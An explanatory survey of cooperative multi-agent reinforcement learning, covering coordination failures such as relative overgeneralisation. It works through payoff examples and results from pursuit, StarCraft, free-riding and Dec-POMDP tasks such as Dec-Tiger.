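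### A rule that makes the whole team start again

Better guarantees are possible without giving the agents more information. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives a rule in which each agent uses only its own past actions and rewards. One intended application is a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for those behind it in ways nobody knows exactly, and the turbines cannot communicate.

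Each agent stores a benchmark action, a benchmark reward and a mood, which is either content or discontent. Rewards are at least 0 and below 1. The rule has two settings, a small number ε and a constant c that is at least the number of agents.

- A content agent plays its benchmark action. With probability ε^c, it experiments with another action instead.
- If its action and reward both match the benchmark, nothing changes.
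- If either differs, the agent accepts the new action and reward as its benchmark with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the new reward, and stays content. Otherwise, it becomes discontent.
- A discontent agent plays at random. After each round it accepts what it has just played and received with the same probability, ε^(1−u), and becomes content.

With ε = 0.01, an agent has a 63% chance of accepting a reward of 0.9, a 10% chance of accepting 0.5 and a 1% chance of accepting 0.

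Suppose two agents in the trap game are content with (0, 0), and one of them experiments with action 2. The reward drops to 0 for both, so both almost certainly become discontent and start playing at random. They keep searching until both have accepted a joint action. The second agent starts searching because its reward changed, without needing a message from the first. Because each agent decides based on a single reward, it does not average the payoff of (2, 2) with those of the mismatches.

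Leaving any settled joint action, good or bad, takes about one experiment. Settling on one requires every agent to accept its reward, which happens with probability of order ε^(n−W), where n is the number of agents and W is the sum of their rewards. As ε shrinks, the joint action with the highest W becomes far easier to enter than the others but no easier to leave. Marden and colleagues prove that the stochastically stable states are exactly those in which all agents are content with a joint action that maximises W. In a common-payoff game, these joint actions are the joint optima.

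The rule guarantees the best total payoff regardless of whether an agent could gain by switching alone, so it can select outcomes that are not equilibria, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Policy-gradient theorems instead guarantee an equilibrium, whose total payoff may be poor.

### How long the long run is

The theorem guarantees only that the share of time the agents spend at the optimum approaches 1 as ε shrinks. They still leave it now and then, and a small ε makes experiments extremely rare.

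The trap game shows the scale of the problem. Multiply all its rewards by 0.9, so that they stay below 1, and set c to 2. An approximate calculation then gives these figures:

| ε | Long-run share of time at the optimum | Rounds between one agent's experiments | Rounds to first agreement from a discontent start | Chance that the first agreement is the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 10,000 | 6 | 24% |
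| 10^−6 | 52% | 10^12 | 55 | 54% |
| 10^−13 | 95% | 10^26 | 1,800 | 95% |

With ε = 0.01, the agents spend most of their time in the inferior block, which has four joint actions and gives only slightly lower rewards. Reaching 95% requires an ε so small that a content agent experiments once in 10^26 rounds. If the agents began in the block, they would in practice never leave.

The result is different if the agents start discontent, because they then search at random before they first settle. At the smallest ε in the table, they would usually agree on the optimum within a few thousand rounds. They agree this quickly only because two agents earning 0.81 or 0.9 need little luck to accept together. The waiting time grows roughly as 1/ε^(n−W). With ten agents earning 0.9 each at the optimum, n − W is 1, and the first agreement would take on the order of 10^13 rounds.

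Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, adapt the rule so that an agent stops experimenting once it receives the maximum reward of 1. They prove that if some joint action gives every agent that reward, the agents reach such a joint action with probability 1 and never leave it. The trap game meets this condition with its original rewards, because (2, 2) gives a reward of exactly 1. But the agents must know in advance that 1 is the maximum, and the proof gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

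### What the rule depends on

Marden and colleagues assume that the game is interdependent, meaning that whatever the agents are currently playing, every group that leaves out at least one agent can change the reward of someone outside it. Otherwise, a discontent agent could search forever without disturbing a partner that is content with a poor outcome. The trap game meets this condition, but Li and colleagues' sparse tables do not, because when one player chooses the wrong action, the reward is 0 whatever its partner does. The theorem therefore does not cover a class of games in which simple gradient learners provably succeed.

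Rewards must also be deterministic. A content agent treats any change in its reward as a reason to reconsider, so random rewards would keep unsettling a team that had found the optimum. Taupin and colleagues address this by having agents hold each action for a whole period, average the rewards and ignore small differences. Smaller values of ε require longer periods, and the agents can no longer distinguish outcomes whose totals are very close.

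Finally, all agents must follow the rule. Shah and Marden (2026) show in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* that if a single agent plays at random for ever, all the others are discontent in every stochastically stable state, so they keep playing at random too. This holds for any interdependent game, including one with a common reward. An agent stuck on one action can also lead the others to a poor outcome, even if that action is part of the best outcome, though the paper's examples of this have separate rewards. Shah and Marden prove that no rule based only on an agent's own actions and rewards can withstand such a partner in every interdependent game, and suggest that a more robust method may need communication or coordination.

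## From one step to many: a two-stage game, pursuit, StarCraft and language models

In a task with several steps, an action also leads to a new situation in which the team may have to coordinate again. In Q-learning, the agent judges the action by the best value it expects there. If a partner's exploration has lowered that value, the agent may avoid the situation and never learn how well the team could do in it.

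### A fork and a meeting point

The standard small example comes from Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*. Two agents start at a fork, where only the first agent's action matters. These are the rules as Matignon and colleagues use them:

| Place | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | First agent plays a | Both go to the meeting point |
| Fork | First agent plays b | Safe end, reward 7 |
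| Meeting point | Both play a, or both play b | Best end |
| Meeting point | One plays a, the other plays b | Penalty k |

Both agents always see where they are. Matignon and colleagues ran plain independent Q-learning for 200 trials of 10,000 rounds each. With k = 0, the learned policies led to the best end in every trial. With k = −100, they led to the best end in 6% of trials and the safe end in the other 94%.

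The partner has no influence at the fork, so the first agent's risk comes one step later, at the meeting point. If matching gives a reward of 10 and the partner chooses at random, each action there is worth 5 when k = 0 and −45 when k = −100, both below the safe 7. These values ignore discounting, which affects both routes equally. With no penalty, however, a few exploratory visits are enough for the agents to start favouring the same action, and its value then rises to nearly 10.

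With k = −100, even a pair that has learned to match has little reason to continue. Each agent explored in 5% of rounds by picking one of the two actions at random, so it strayed from its favourite in 2.5% of rounds. The favourite is therefore worth 10 × 0.975 − 100 × 0.025 = 7.25 on average, barely more than the safe end.

A single mismatch can undo this small advantage. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.1, it lowers the first agent's estimate at the meeting point from 7.25 to about −3.5. On the agent's next visit, its estimate for action a at the fork drops to about 6.2, and it switches to the safe route. From then on it reaches the meeting point only by exploring, in one round out of 40. It would need about two dozen matches in a row to bring the estimate at the fork back above 7, which takes close to 1,000 rounds. The partner has a 2.5% chance of straying on each visit, so another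 mismatch has a 45% chance of interrupting the recovery. If the agent does return to the best route, it runs the 2.5% risk every round, and after about 40 rounds on average, another mismatch sends it back to the safe route.

The other methods in the study had these success rates. In the random version, the safe end pays 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of 7:

| Learner | Fixed, k = 0 | Fixed, k = −100 | Random, k = 0 | Random, k = −100 |
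|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 100% | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| WoLF-PHC | 100% | 8% | 100% | 14% |
| Distributed | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39% |

Every failed run finished at the safe end. Distributed Q-learning ignores the penalty, but it also ignores the zero payoffs at the safe end when that end's payoff is random, so it values that end at 14. No method reliably handled a penalty and a random payoff together.

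### What the agents could have known

In the fixed game, an agent at the meeting point can always work out what its partner did. If it played a and received the penalty, its partner must have played b. The partner's past actions are therefore not really hidden, but an independent learner doesn't use this information.

Even with complete knowledge of the game, two agents could pick different optima, as in the penalty game.

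Boutilier solves this by including the history of coordination in the state used for planning. Suppose the agents agree to choose at random until they match and then to repeat that choice. The meeting point then becomes two states, one before the first match and one after. The state after the match is worth 10, and past mismatches don't lower that value. In the state before it, the agents can weigh the likely losses from mismatching against the rewards that would follow a match, and they may sensibly decide not to try.

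Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use this trade-off to criticise methods that pursue the best equilibrium no matter how much reward the agents lose along the way. In their version, the safe end gives a reward of 6, and random choices at the meeting point average 0. If matching gives 10 and mismatching gives −10, the agents mismatch once on average before they match. That mismatch leaves them 16 behind the safe route, and each later round at the best end gains 4, so they catch up after four such rounds.

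With a penalty of −100 and a safe reward of 7, the expected loss is 107, and agents need 36 rounds to recover it. That loss is still small over a trial of 10,000 rounds. But for agents that discount future rounds, trying is worthwhile only if they value each round at more than about 97% of the one before it, so less patient agents are right to choose the safe end.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier propose learners that estimate this loss for themselves. Each agent keeps probabilistic beliefs about the payoffs and about its partner's strategy. It values an action by the reward it expects, by what it might learn from the action and by how the action might change the partner's later choices. The agent has to see its partner's actions to do this, so it is not an independent learner.

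### When plain Q-learning copes

In Wei and Luke's experiments, plain Q-learning solved Boutilier's game in all 10,000 runs, and none of the other methods failed in more than four. Their runs lasted 30,000 rounds, and they tuned the settings separately for each method and game, whereas Matignon and colleagues used the same constant exploration rate for every learner. The penalties may also have differed. The 6% success rate therefore applies to one set-up and does not mean that plain Q-learning must fail in this game.

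Plain Q-learning did worse in two other games from Wei and Luke's study. In the first, the values that agents carry back from later states are misleading, but the immediate rewards are not. Plain Q-learners found a correct policy in 34% of runs, compared with 100% for lenient, hysteretic and distributed learners. In the second, both the immediate rewards and the later values are misleading. Plain Q-learning's success rate fell to 5%, while the three optimistic methods all stayed above 92%.

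Wei and Luke counted a policy as correct if agents following it from the start would act optimally. They also checked whether the agents had learned the right joint action in every state, including states that a correct policy never visits. In the second game, plain Q-learners had done so in only 2 of 10,000 runs.

### Two predators and one prey

Agents that move around face the same difficulty in a pursuit task. Matignon and colleagues put two predators and one prey on a 10 by 10 grid whose opposite edges join. Each predator can move in four directions or stand still, and sees where both predators are relative to the prey, so each predator's table has 100 × 100 × 5 = 50,000 values. The prey moves at random, and a predator's action doesn't have its intended effect in up to 20% of cases.

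To capture the prey, both predators must be next to it. One then moves onto the prey's cell while the other stands still in support. Both predators receive 10 for a capture. If one moves onto the prey without support, or both end up in the same cell, they each receive −50.

Suppose both predators are in position and the partner chooses at random. Leaving aside stray movements and the prey's own move, a predator that moves onto the prey captures it only if its partner stands still, which happens one time in five. Its expected reward is 10/5 − 50 × 4/5 = −38. If it stands still, its partner makes the capture one time in five, for an expected reward of 2. Both predators therefore learn to wait. Moving has a positive expected reward only if the partner stands still more than 83% of the time.

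The learners alternated between 1,000 steps of learning and 1,000 steps of following what they had learned. After 10,000 such trials, hysteretic learners and WoLF-PHC made about 40 captures per trial and distributed Q-learners about 25. Plain Q-learners made the fewest, and their policies never stabilized.

Captures alone give a misleading picture of how well the methods did, because one penalty cancels five captures. The last 1,000 trials give these approximate totals:

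| Learner | Captures per trial | Penalties per trial | Reward per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic | 40 | 3.3 | 230 |
| WoLF-PHC | 40 | 3.7 | 210 |
| Distributed | 25 | 6.1 | −55 |
| Plain Q-learning | Fewer than 25 | 2.3 | Less than 134 |

The distributed learners would have earned more by never hunting. Their rule made them ignore the penalties they needed to avoid. Plain Q-learners had the fewest penalties, and with only seven captures per trial they would have earned more than the distributed learners.

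In the largest task, 270 small actuators push an object across a surface. Each has its own learner, which observes the object's position but not the other actuators' actions. Sixteen actuators affect the object at any moment. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and -50 for touching the east or west edge. The best policies reach the goal in about three steps, but after 300 trials plain Q-learners needed about 20 and touched an edge about four times. Matignon and colleagues observed the object moving in circles, away from the edges. The actuators had learned to work together to avoid the penalty before they learned to reach the goal.

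### How the penalty changes a joint hunt

A table of values is impractical when there are many agents or the observations are complex, so researchers use neural networks to estimate values or choose actions. A common test is a version of predator-prey in which two predators must catch the prey at the same time, and the team receives a penalty if one tries alone.

A simplified calculation shows how the size of the penalty matters. Let a joint catch pay 10 and a lone attempt cost p. A predator is next to the prey, and q is the probability that its partner is also there and tries to catch it. The expected rewards are

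Catch: 10q − p(1 − q)

Wait: −pq

because a partner that tries alone also costs the team p. Catching is better only if q is above p/(10 + 2p). Early in training, the partner might be in position half the time and choose at random among six actions, which makes q equal to 1/12, or 8.3%. Any penalty larger than 1 then teaches the predator to wait.

The optimistic rule of Zhang and colleagues can reverse this preference. In this one-step example, it scores each action by the average of exp(βR), where R is the reward and a higher β means more optimism. The third column gives the β above which catching scores higher than waiting when q is 1/12:

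| Penalty | Chance of help needed without optimism | β needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.23 |
| 50 | 45% | 0.24 |

Once the penalty is large, increasing it further hardly raises the required optimism, because exp(βR) cannot fall below zero. A β of 0.24 is enough for any penalty in this example. If q were smaller, the agents would need more optimism. If the prey were sometimes harder to catch, they would again struggle to tell bad luck from a partner's mistake.

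Optimistic versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, apply a similar idea to neural networks. Zhang and colleagues describe them as favouring higher value estimates early in training, so that agents don't stop trying a joint action too soon.

Ordinary PPO lacks this protection. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent PPO on a joint hunt with a penalty of −2 and concluded that it is prone to relative overgeneralisation, like many methods that train a shared team value. Yet their main experiments, on a much more complicated task, are among the best-known successes of independent learning.

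### Independent PPO on StarCraft

StarCraft II is a video game in which players command armies. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) takes small battles from it and gives every unit on one side its own agent. Each agent acts on its own limited view, and all agents share one team reward. The game's built-in program controls the enemy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set this program to its hardest level and tested 16 battles, called maps.

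In independent PPO, each agent has a policy network and a second network, the critic, that predicts future reward from the agent's own observations. The advantage A of an action measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. If ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, the policy is trained to maximise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose that an action had a probability of 30%. If its outcome was better than predicted, the formula gives no further gain for raising the probability above 36%. If the outcome was worse, there is no further gain for lowering it below 24%. The same data can therefore change the policy only so much.

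MAPPO uses the same method but gives the critic the full state of the battle during training. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared their median win rates after 10 million steps with figures from an early paper on MAPPO:

| Map | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% |
| 3m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100% | 100% |

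On the first three maps, independent PPO also beat QMIX, which trains one team value built from the agents' own values. Independent PPO was generally better and more stable than independent Q-learning with neural networks.

These results are from 2020, and the MAPPO figures come from an early stage of that method, so better tuning might have closed part of the gap. But when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their own critics the full state, including what had been hidden from them, the agents did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps. They suggest that the full state is larger and may contain irrelevant details that make learning harder.

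Without clipping, the agents performed poorly on all six maps in that part of the study, and lowering the learning rate did not produce the same benefit. Also clipping the changes in the critic's predictions helped on some maps. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping prevents the most damaging updates when the other agents' behaviour changes. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that clipping helps. PPO's clipping was designed for single agents, which have no changing partners, so its benefit here may have other causes.

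Clipping also cannot remove the cause of relative overgeneralisation. It limits the size of an update but does not change which outcomes count as better or worse than predicted. If an agent's action usually brings a penalty because its partner fails to join in, A is still negative on average, so the action becomes less likely.

### How independent the agents were

The StarCraft agents were less independent than the name suggests, because they all shared the same network weights. Each agent chose actions from its own observations, but every agent's experience trained the same policy and critic, so any change to the policy applied to all of them. Each agent in effect had its partners' policies and value estimates, because they were identical to its own, and only their observations were hidden from it.

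Shared weights can solve part of the coordination problem. In the penalty game, two agents with the same preferences can't drift towards opposite optima, because a lucky reward for action a makes both favour it. The same would happen at Boutilier's meeting point. Sharing doesn't help with a task like pursuit, where one agent must move while the other stands still, unless their observations differ enough for the network to produce different behaviour for each.

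Sharing weights does not remove every trap either. In Li and colleagues' trap game, the players start with equal probabilities of choosing the best action, and the gradient lowers both, so two players with one shared set of preferences would fall into the same trap. This is consistent with the difficulty independent PPO had on the joint hunt.

Coordination mistakes probably did less harm in the battles than in the hunt. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that because a battle unfolds over time, the agents can replace one difficult simultaneous choice with a series of easier ones. For example, a unit that attacks before its teammates can still do damage, and they can join in a moment later, while a predator that attacks too soon in the joint hunt only brings a penalty. The researchers concluded that relative overgeneralisation did not seem to be an obstacle on these maps, and asked whether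 it matters much in practice.

Their results support that conclusion for SMAC but provide little evidence about tasks with a large penalty for acting alone. The same method succeeded on one kind of task and did less well on the other, which suggests that the rewards mattered more than the number of agents or the complexity of the environment.

SMAC also has a weakness that makes hidden observations matter less. On many maps, battles start in much the same way each time, so agents can win some of them with a policy that depends only on how much time has passed. An agent does not need to know what its teammates see if it can predict where they will be. A later version, SMACv2, randomises the units and their starting positions so that agents have to respond to what they observe.

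### Sharing the reward but not the work

Teams can also settle on a poor division of labour. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) study agents that share a reward but are each penalised for their own effort. They found that agents trained with independent PPO consistently learned to free-ride, with one agent leaving most of the work to its partner.

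Their simplest example has two agents that can each work or not. Both receive 1 if at least one of them works. Suppose working reduces an agent's own reward by 0.1. If its partner works with probability x, the agent always gets 0.9 by working and gets x on average by not working. So if the partner works more than 90% of the time, the agent does better by stopping. The partner then has even more reason to continue, and the pair settles into an equilibrium in which one agent does all the work.

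Even if working carried no penalty, the agent would have little reason to learn to work. Its effort changes the reward only when its partner fails to work, which happens with probability 1 − x. If the partner works 99% of the time, effort raises the expected reward by only 0.01. The policy gradient is then so small that the agent may never learn to contribute.

In this example, free-riding does not reduce the pair's total reward. One agent working subtracts 0.1 from the total, and two working would subtract 0.2 without earning anything more. Free-riding does harm when partners change. If two free-riders meet, neither works and both receive 0. Two workers from different training runs would succeed but duplicate their effort.

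Qu and colleagues' remedy is to make each agent cautious about its partner. The agent imagines that the partner might behave worse than usual, to a degree set by a parameter τ. For a fixed action, its value is

−(1/τ) log E[exp(−τu)]

where u is the reward minus the agent's own cost. This is the formula for risk-averse agents from the penalty game, with θ = −τ. If the partner works 95% of the time, an agent that maximises its ordinary average prefers not to work, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. Once τ is above about 1.4, the small chance of receiving nothing weighs enough for the agent to prefer working.

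Qu and colleagues prove that enough caution limits free-riding in two-agent games where the reward is symmetric and both agents have the same cost function. For any chosen limit δ, the agents' effort costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium once the level of caution, τ, is above C/δ², where C depends on the game and on how randomly the agents act. Halving δ therefore requires four times as much caution under this guarantee.

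They added this caution to independent PPO and compared the two methods on several cooperative tasks. The cautious agents stopped free-riding and worked more reliably with partners they had not trained with. In a preliminary, small-scale experiment, the approach also worked for teams of language models fine-tuned to collaborate.

Caution helps here because one agent's work is enough, so the safest response to an unreliable partner is to do the work. In a joint hunt, where a lone attempt brings a penalty, the safest response to such a partner is to do nothing, and the agents need optimism to discover that acting together earns a higher reward.

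## When agents see different parts of the world

In most of the games so far, every agent could see the whole situation, and only its partner's actions or plans were hidden. A robot in a warehouse or a player on a football pitch usually sees only part of it, while teammates see other parts. Such a team can lose reward because it lacks the information to do better, or because it settles on a poor joint policy despite having enough information.

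### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of such a team is the Dec-POMDP. In Amato's version it consists of:

- a set of agents, each with its own list of actions
- a set of states s, with a probability b_0 for each possible starting state
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a leads from state s to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward that all the agents share
- a list of possible observations for each agent
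- O(a, s′, o), the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o after a has led to s′
- a number of steps H, called the horizon, or a discount factor γ for tasks without a fixed end

Agent i can't see s directly, so it chooses actions using only its history h_i, the list of its own actions and observations so far. Its policy gives an action for each history, and a joint policy consists of one policy for each agent.

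At least one optimal joint policy is deterministic, so a planner with the complete model could in principle find it by checking every deterministic joint policy. But the number of these policies grows extremely fast with the length of the task. An agent with three actions and two possible observations has 2,187 deterministic policies for a three-step task, so two such agents have about 4.8 million joint policies. A fourth step raises the number to about 2 × 10^14. In the worst case, finding the best joint policy takes essentially doubly exponential time.

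An independent Q-learner in a Dec-POMDP keeps one value for each combination of its own history and action. In a slightly shortened form of Amato's formula, that value is

Q_i(h_i, a_i) = Σ P(h_−i, a_−i | h_i, a_i) · [r + γV_i]

The sum runs over everything the other agents may have seen and done. For each case, r is the expected reward, and V_i is the value that agent i expects from its best action at the next step. In a game with one state, the weights depended only on how the partners behave, but here they also depend on what the partners are likely to have seen, given what agent i has seen. A low reward may therefore also mean that a partner responded sensibly to a different observation.

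### A prize behind one of two doors

A small example shows the two kinds of loss separately. A prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Agent 1 sees which door hides the prize, while agent 2 gets a hint that is right 90% of the time. The agents do not communicate, and each either goes to one of the doors or waits.

| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both go to the prize door | 10 |
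| Both wait | 6 |
| Exactly one waits | 0 |
| Anything else | −10 |

If the agents shared their observations, they could both go to the prize door and earn 10 every time. Without sharing, the best they can do is for agent 1 to go to the prize door and agent 2 to follow its hint, which earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average. None of the 81 deterministic joint policies does better. They lose the other two points because agent 2 has a poorer view, and no learning method can recover them.

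If both agents always wait, they earn 6. This is an equilibrium, because an agent that goes to a door alone earns 0. Independent learners also start out in this direction, as their local values against a random partner show:

| Action | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 2 |
| Go to the prize door (agent 1) or the hinted door (agent 2) | 0 | −0.67 |

The more often one agent waits, the more attractive waiting becomes to the other. If the partner always either waits or goes to the door indicated by its information, going to a door is better than waiting only when the partner goes in more than 43% of rounds. The team therefore loses two points because each agent sees only part of the world, and another two because the agents fail to coordinate.

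Suppose that agent 1 tells agent 2 what it sees in every round. The best possible reward rises from 8 to 10, but for each agent, when its partner acts randomly, waiting is still worth 2 and the prize door is worth 0. Both agents still start by waiting and can still end up with 6. If they do, sharing the observation hasn't raised their reward, and their coordination loss has grown from two points to four.

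Ranking actions by their highest reward worked in the climbing game but solves only part of the problem here. Agent 1 correctly prefers the prize door, with a highest reward of 10, to waiting, with 6. But agent 2's hint is sometimes wrong, so the game's fixed payoffs look random to it, and it has sometimes earned 10 by going against the hint. Both doors therefore have a highest reward of 10 for agent 2, and the ranking gives it no reason to follow the hint. If agent 2 always goes against the hint while agent 1 goes to the prize door, they average −8.

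### Person-by-person optimality

In control theory, a joint policy is person-by-person optimal if no agent can improve the team's reward by changing its own policy alone. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, write this condition as

J(π_i*, π_−i*) ≥ J(π_i, π_−i*)

for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i, where J is the team's expected total reward. For a team with a shared reward, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. A globally optimal policy must also be at least as good as every joint policy that differs from it in several agents' parts at once.

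The two-door game has four deterministic policies that are person-by-person optimal. One earns 8, one earns 6, and two earn 7.2. In the first of the two that earn 7.2, each agent goes left when its information points left and otherwise waits. The second is the same, but with right instead of left. A team can therefore learn to cooperate at one door and never at the other.

Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP) is a planning method that looks for such policies. As *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) describes it, JESP fixes every agent's policy except one, calculates that agent's best reply, and moves on to the next agent until no policy changes. Each change raises the shared reward, so the search has to stop. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) notes that the result is a Nash equilibrium but only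 a local optimum. If the search starts with both agents waiting in the two-door game, it stops immediately because each agent's best reply is to keep waiting.

JESP uses the complete model, including every probability and reward, so it fails because it changes one policy at a time, not because it lacks information. Separate learners would also have trouble using this method because, as Amato points out, they would have to communicate whose turn it is to change policy.

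The outcome of such a search depends on where it starts. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, two agents earn 2 if both play *a*, 6 if both play *b*, and −10 if they differ. An agent's best reply is *a* if its partner plays *a* more than 57% of the time. If both agents start by playing *a* 90% of the time and take turns switching to their best reply, they end up with 2. If both start at 10%, they end up with 6.

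To address this, Sinha and colleagues start with the risk-seeking formula from the penalty game and gradually return to the ordinary average. In the two-door game, if the partner acts at random, both agents prefer a door to waiting once the risk parameter θ is above about 0.1. Agent 2 still prefers the hinted door, because the formula depends on how often each reward occurs. But risk-seeking has no effect against a partner that always waits, because going to a door then earns 0 for certain. Sinha and colleagues therefore move each agent only part of the way towards its best reply, so that its partner still sees some variety. Their planner performed as well as the leading methods on several standard test problems.

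According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), person-by-person optimality may guarantee a global optimum in static teams, where no agent's action affects what another observes, if the cost is convex and some minor conditions hold. With a convex cost, the cost of a choice halfway between two joint choices is never higher than the average of their costs. The two-door game has no such choice halfway between waiting and going to a door, and randomising does not provide one. If each agent goes to the door its information indicates with probability g and otherwise waits, the expected reward is 8g² + 6(1 − g)². This is 6 at g = 0, falls to about 3.4 at g = 3/7, and then rises to 8 at g = 1.

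### Gradient learners on a soccer field

In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000) proved that when policy-gradient learners each see only part of the world, their separate updates together follow the gradient of the team's reward. Li and colleagues later proved the same for games with one state.

They also compared the game's equilibria with the points where such learners can stop. Every strict equilibrium, where any change by a single agent lowers the reward, is a local optimum for the gradient. But some local optima are not equilibria, which could not happen in the one-state games. For example, suppose one agent must choose left or right twice and has no memory, so it cannot tell the second choice from the first. It earns 10 for going right both times, 6 for going left both times and 0 otherwise. If it goes right with probability p each time, its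 expected reward is 10p² + 6(1 − p)². At p = 0, a small increase in p lowers this reward, so a gradient learner keeps going left. This is not an equilibrium, because the agent could earn 10 by switching to always going right.

Gradient learners can also escape an equilibrium that is not strict. Peshkin and colleagues tested a version of Boutilier's game in which the reward is 5 at the safe end, and at the meeting point it is 10 if the agents' actions match and −10 if they don't. The agents usually moved towards the safe end at first, but in all ten runs they ended up with rewards close to 10. When the first agent always takes the safe route, the second agent's choice at the meeting point doesn't affect the reward. But the softmax rule never reduces a probability to exactly zero, so the pair still visited the meeting point occasionally, and the second agent gradually committed to one action.

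In their soccer game, two learners play on a 6 by 5 grid against one opponent with a fixed strategy. A player can move in four directions, stay or pass the ball, and the team receives 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Each player knows who has the ball but otherwise sees only whether the four neighbouring cells are open, occupied or outside the field.

Peshkin and colleagues compared these separate gradient learners with a central Q-learner that controlled both players. The central learner appeared to find the best joint policy when it could see the whole field. When it had only the two players' local observations, it sometimes found a good policy and sometimes a bad one. The gradient learners did considerably better, although each saw only one of the two views.

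Extra information did not make up for an unsuitable learning method. Q-learning is unreliable when different situations look the same, and its final policy always takes the same action in all of them, whereas the gradient learners could randomise. The gradient learners also worked as a team, since they did significantly worse without the pass action, both against an opponent that chased the ball and against one that guarded its goal.

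The experiment does not show how much of the remaining loss came from poor coordination, because finding the best policy for players with partial views would have taken too much computation. In an informal test against one defender and more than two ball-chasers, the learners mostly rushed to their own goal and stayed there. They may have been stuck in an equilibrium like the one where both agents wait, or defending may have been the best policy for an outnumbered team.

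### Four predators with coarse vision

Matignon and colleagues also tested a pursuit task in which four predators must surround one prey on a 7 by 7 grid. Each predator sees each of the other four animals only as near or far in one of eight directions, which gives 16 possible observations per animal and 65,536 combinations. If no two animals share a cell, the others can be arranged around a predator in about 4.7 million ways, so each combination covers about 71 arrangements on average.

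The researchers ran each method five times, with 10,000 learning trials per run:

| Learner | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | First captures after more than 5,000 trials, then rapid but unstable improvement |
| Hysteretic | First captures at about the same time, then slow improvement |
| Distributed | Did not learn to coordinate |
| WoLF-PHC | About 100 captures per trial in three runs and none in the other two |

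With two predators and precise vision, distributed Q-learners had made more captures than plain ones. Matignon and colleagues attribute the distributed learners' failure here to the coarse vision. An action may lead to a capture in one arrangement and achieve nothing in another that looks identical. A distributed Q-learner keeps only the success in its value estimate, as agent 2 does after earning 10 by going against its hint.

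This explanation is plausible, but the two pursuit tasks also differ in the number of predators and in their rewards. The first task had heavy penalties for failed attempts, and Matignon and colleagues consider noise the main difficulty in the second. Testing four predators with precise vision would show how much the coarse vision matters.

In *Deep Maximum Q-Learning*, Dam (2022) trained neural networks on a joint hunt with a penalty for acting alone, and found that an optimistic method can prevent relative overgeneralisation even when the hunters have only partial observations. The method groups similar histories, stores a high value estimate for each group and action, and trains the network on these estimates. The stored values decay after use, so a lucky overestimate does not last, and the learner can later switch to ordinary averages.

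### What standard benchmarks test

Agents may do well on a partly observed task without being good at handling missing information. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained policies with and without memory on 37 benchmark scenarios, including StarCraft battles, cooperative cooking and the card game Hanabi. Memory improved the reward in only 43% of them, so in the rest an agent could do equally well by reacting to what it currently saw.

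Tessera and colleagues also distinguish hidden facts about the environment from hidden information that a teammate has. To detect the second kind, they measure how much one agent's history helps predict another agent's action, beyond what can be predicted from the other agent's own history.

Neither test would detect the observation loss in the two-door game. The agents act only once, so memory is useless. If agent 2 follows its hint, the hint alone determines its action, so knowing what agent 1 saw doesn't help predict it. But the team still loses two points because of agent 2's poorer view. Measuring that loss requires comparing the team with one that shares its observations.

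### Telling learners what their partners may have seen

A more direct test is to give independent learners information about their partners' histories. Mandersloot (2020), in *Exploring the effects of conditioning Independent Q-Learners on the sufficient plan-time statistic*, did this in Dec-Tiger, a standard two-agent problem. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure behind the other. At each of three steps, each agent listens or opens a door:

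| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

If both agents listen, each has an 85% chance of hearing the tiger on the correct side. Opening any door resets the tiger to a random side, and the agents are not told. Under the best policy, both agents listen twice, and each opens a door only if it heard the tiger behind the other door both times. This earns about 5 in total.

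The game also has bad equilibria. If both agents open the left door at the first step, they average −15 for that step. They would get −2 if both listened, but if only one switches to listening, the average drops to −46.

Mandersloot's learners received a probability distribution called the plan-time sufficient statistic. *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020) defines it as the probability of each state and each combination of the agents' observation sequences, given the starting probabilities and the joint policy so far. Mandersloot's version also includes the agents' past actions. After both agents have listened once, for example, the distribution gives a 36% chance that the tiger is on the left and that both heard it there, but neither agent knows what the other heard.

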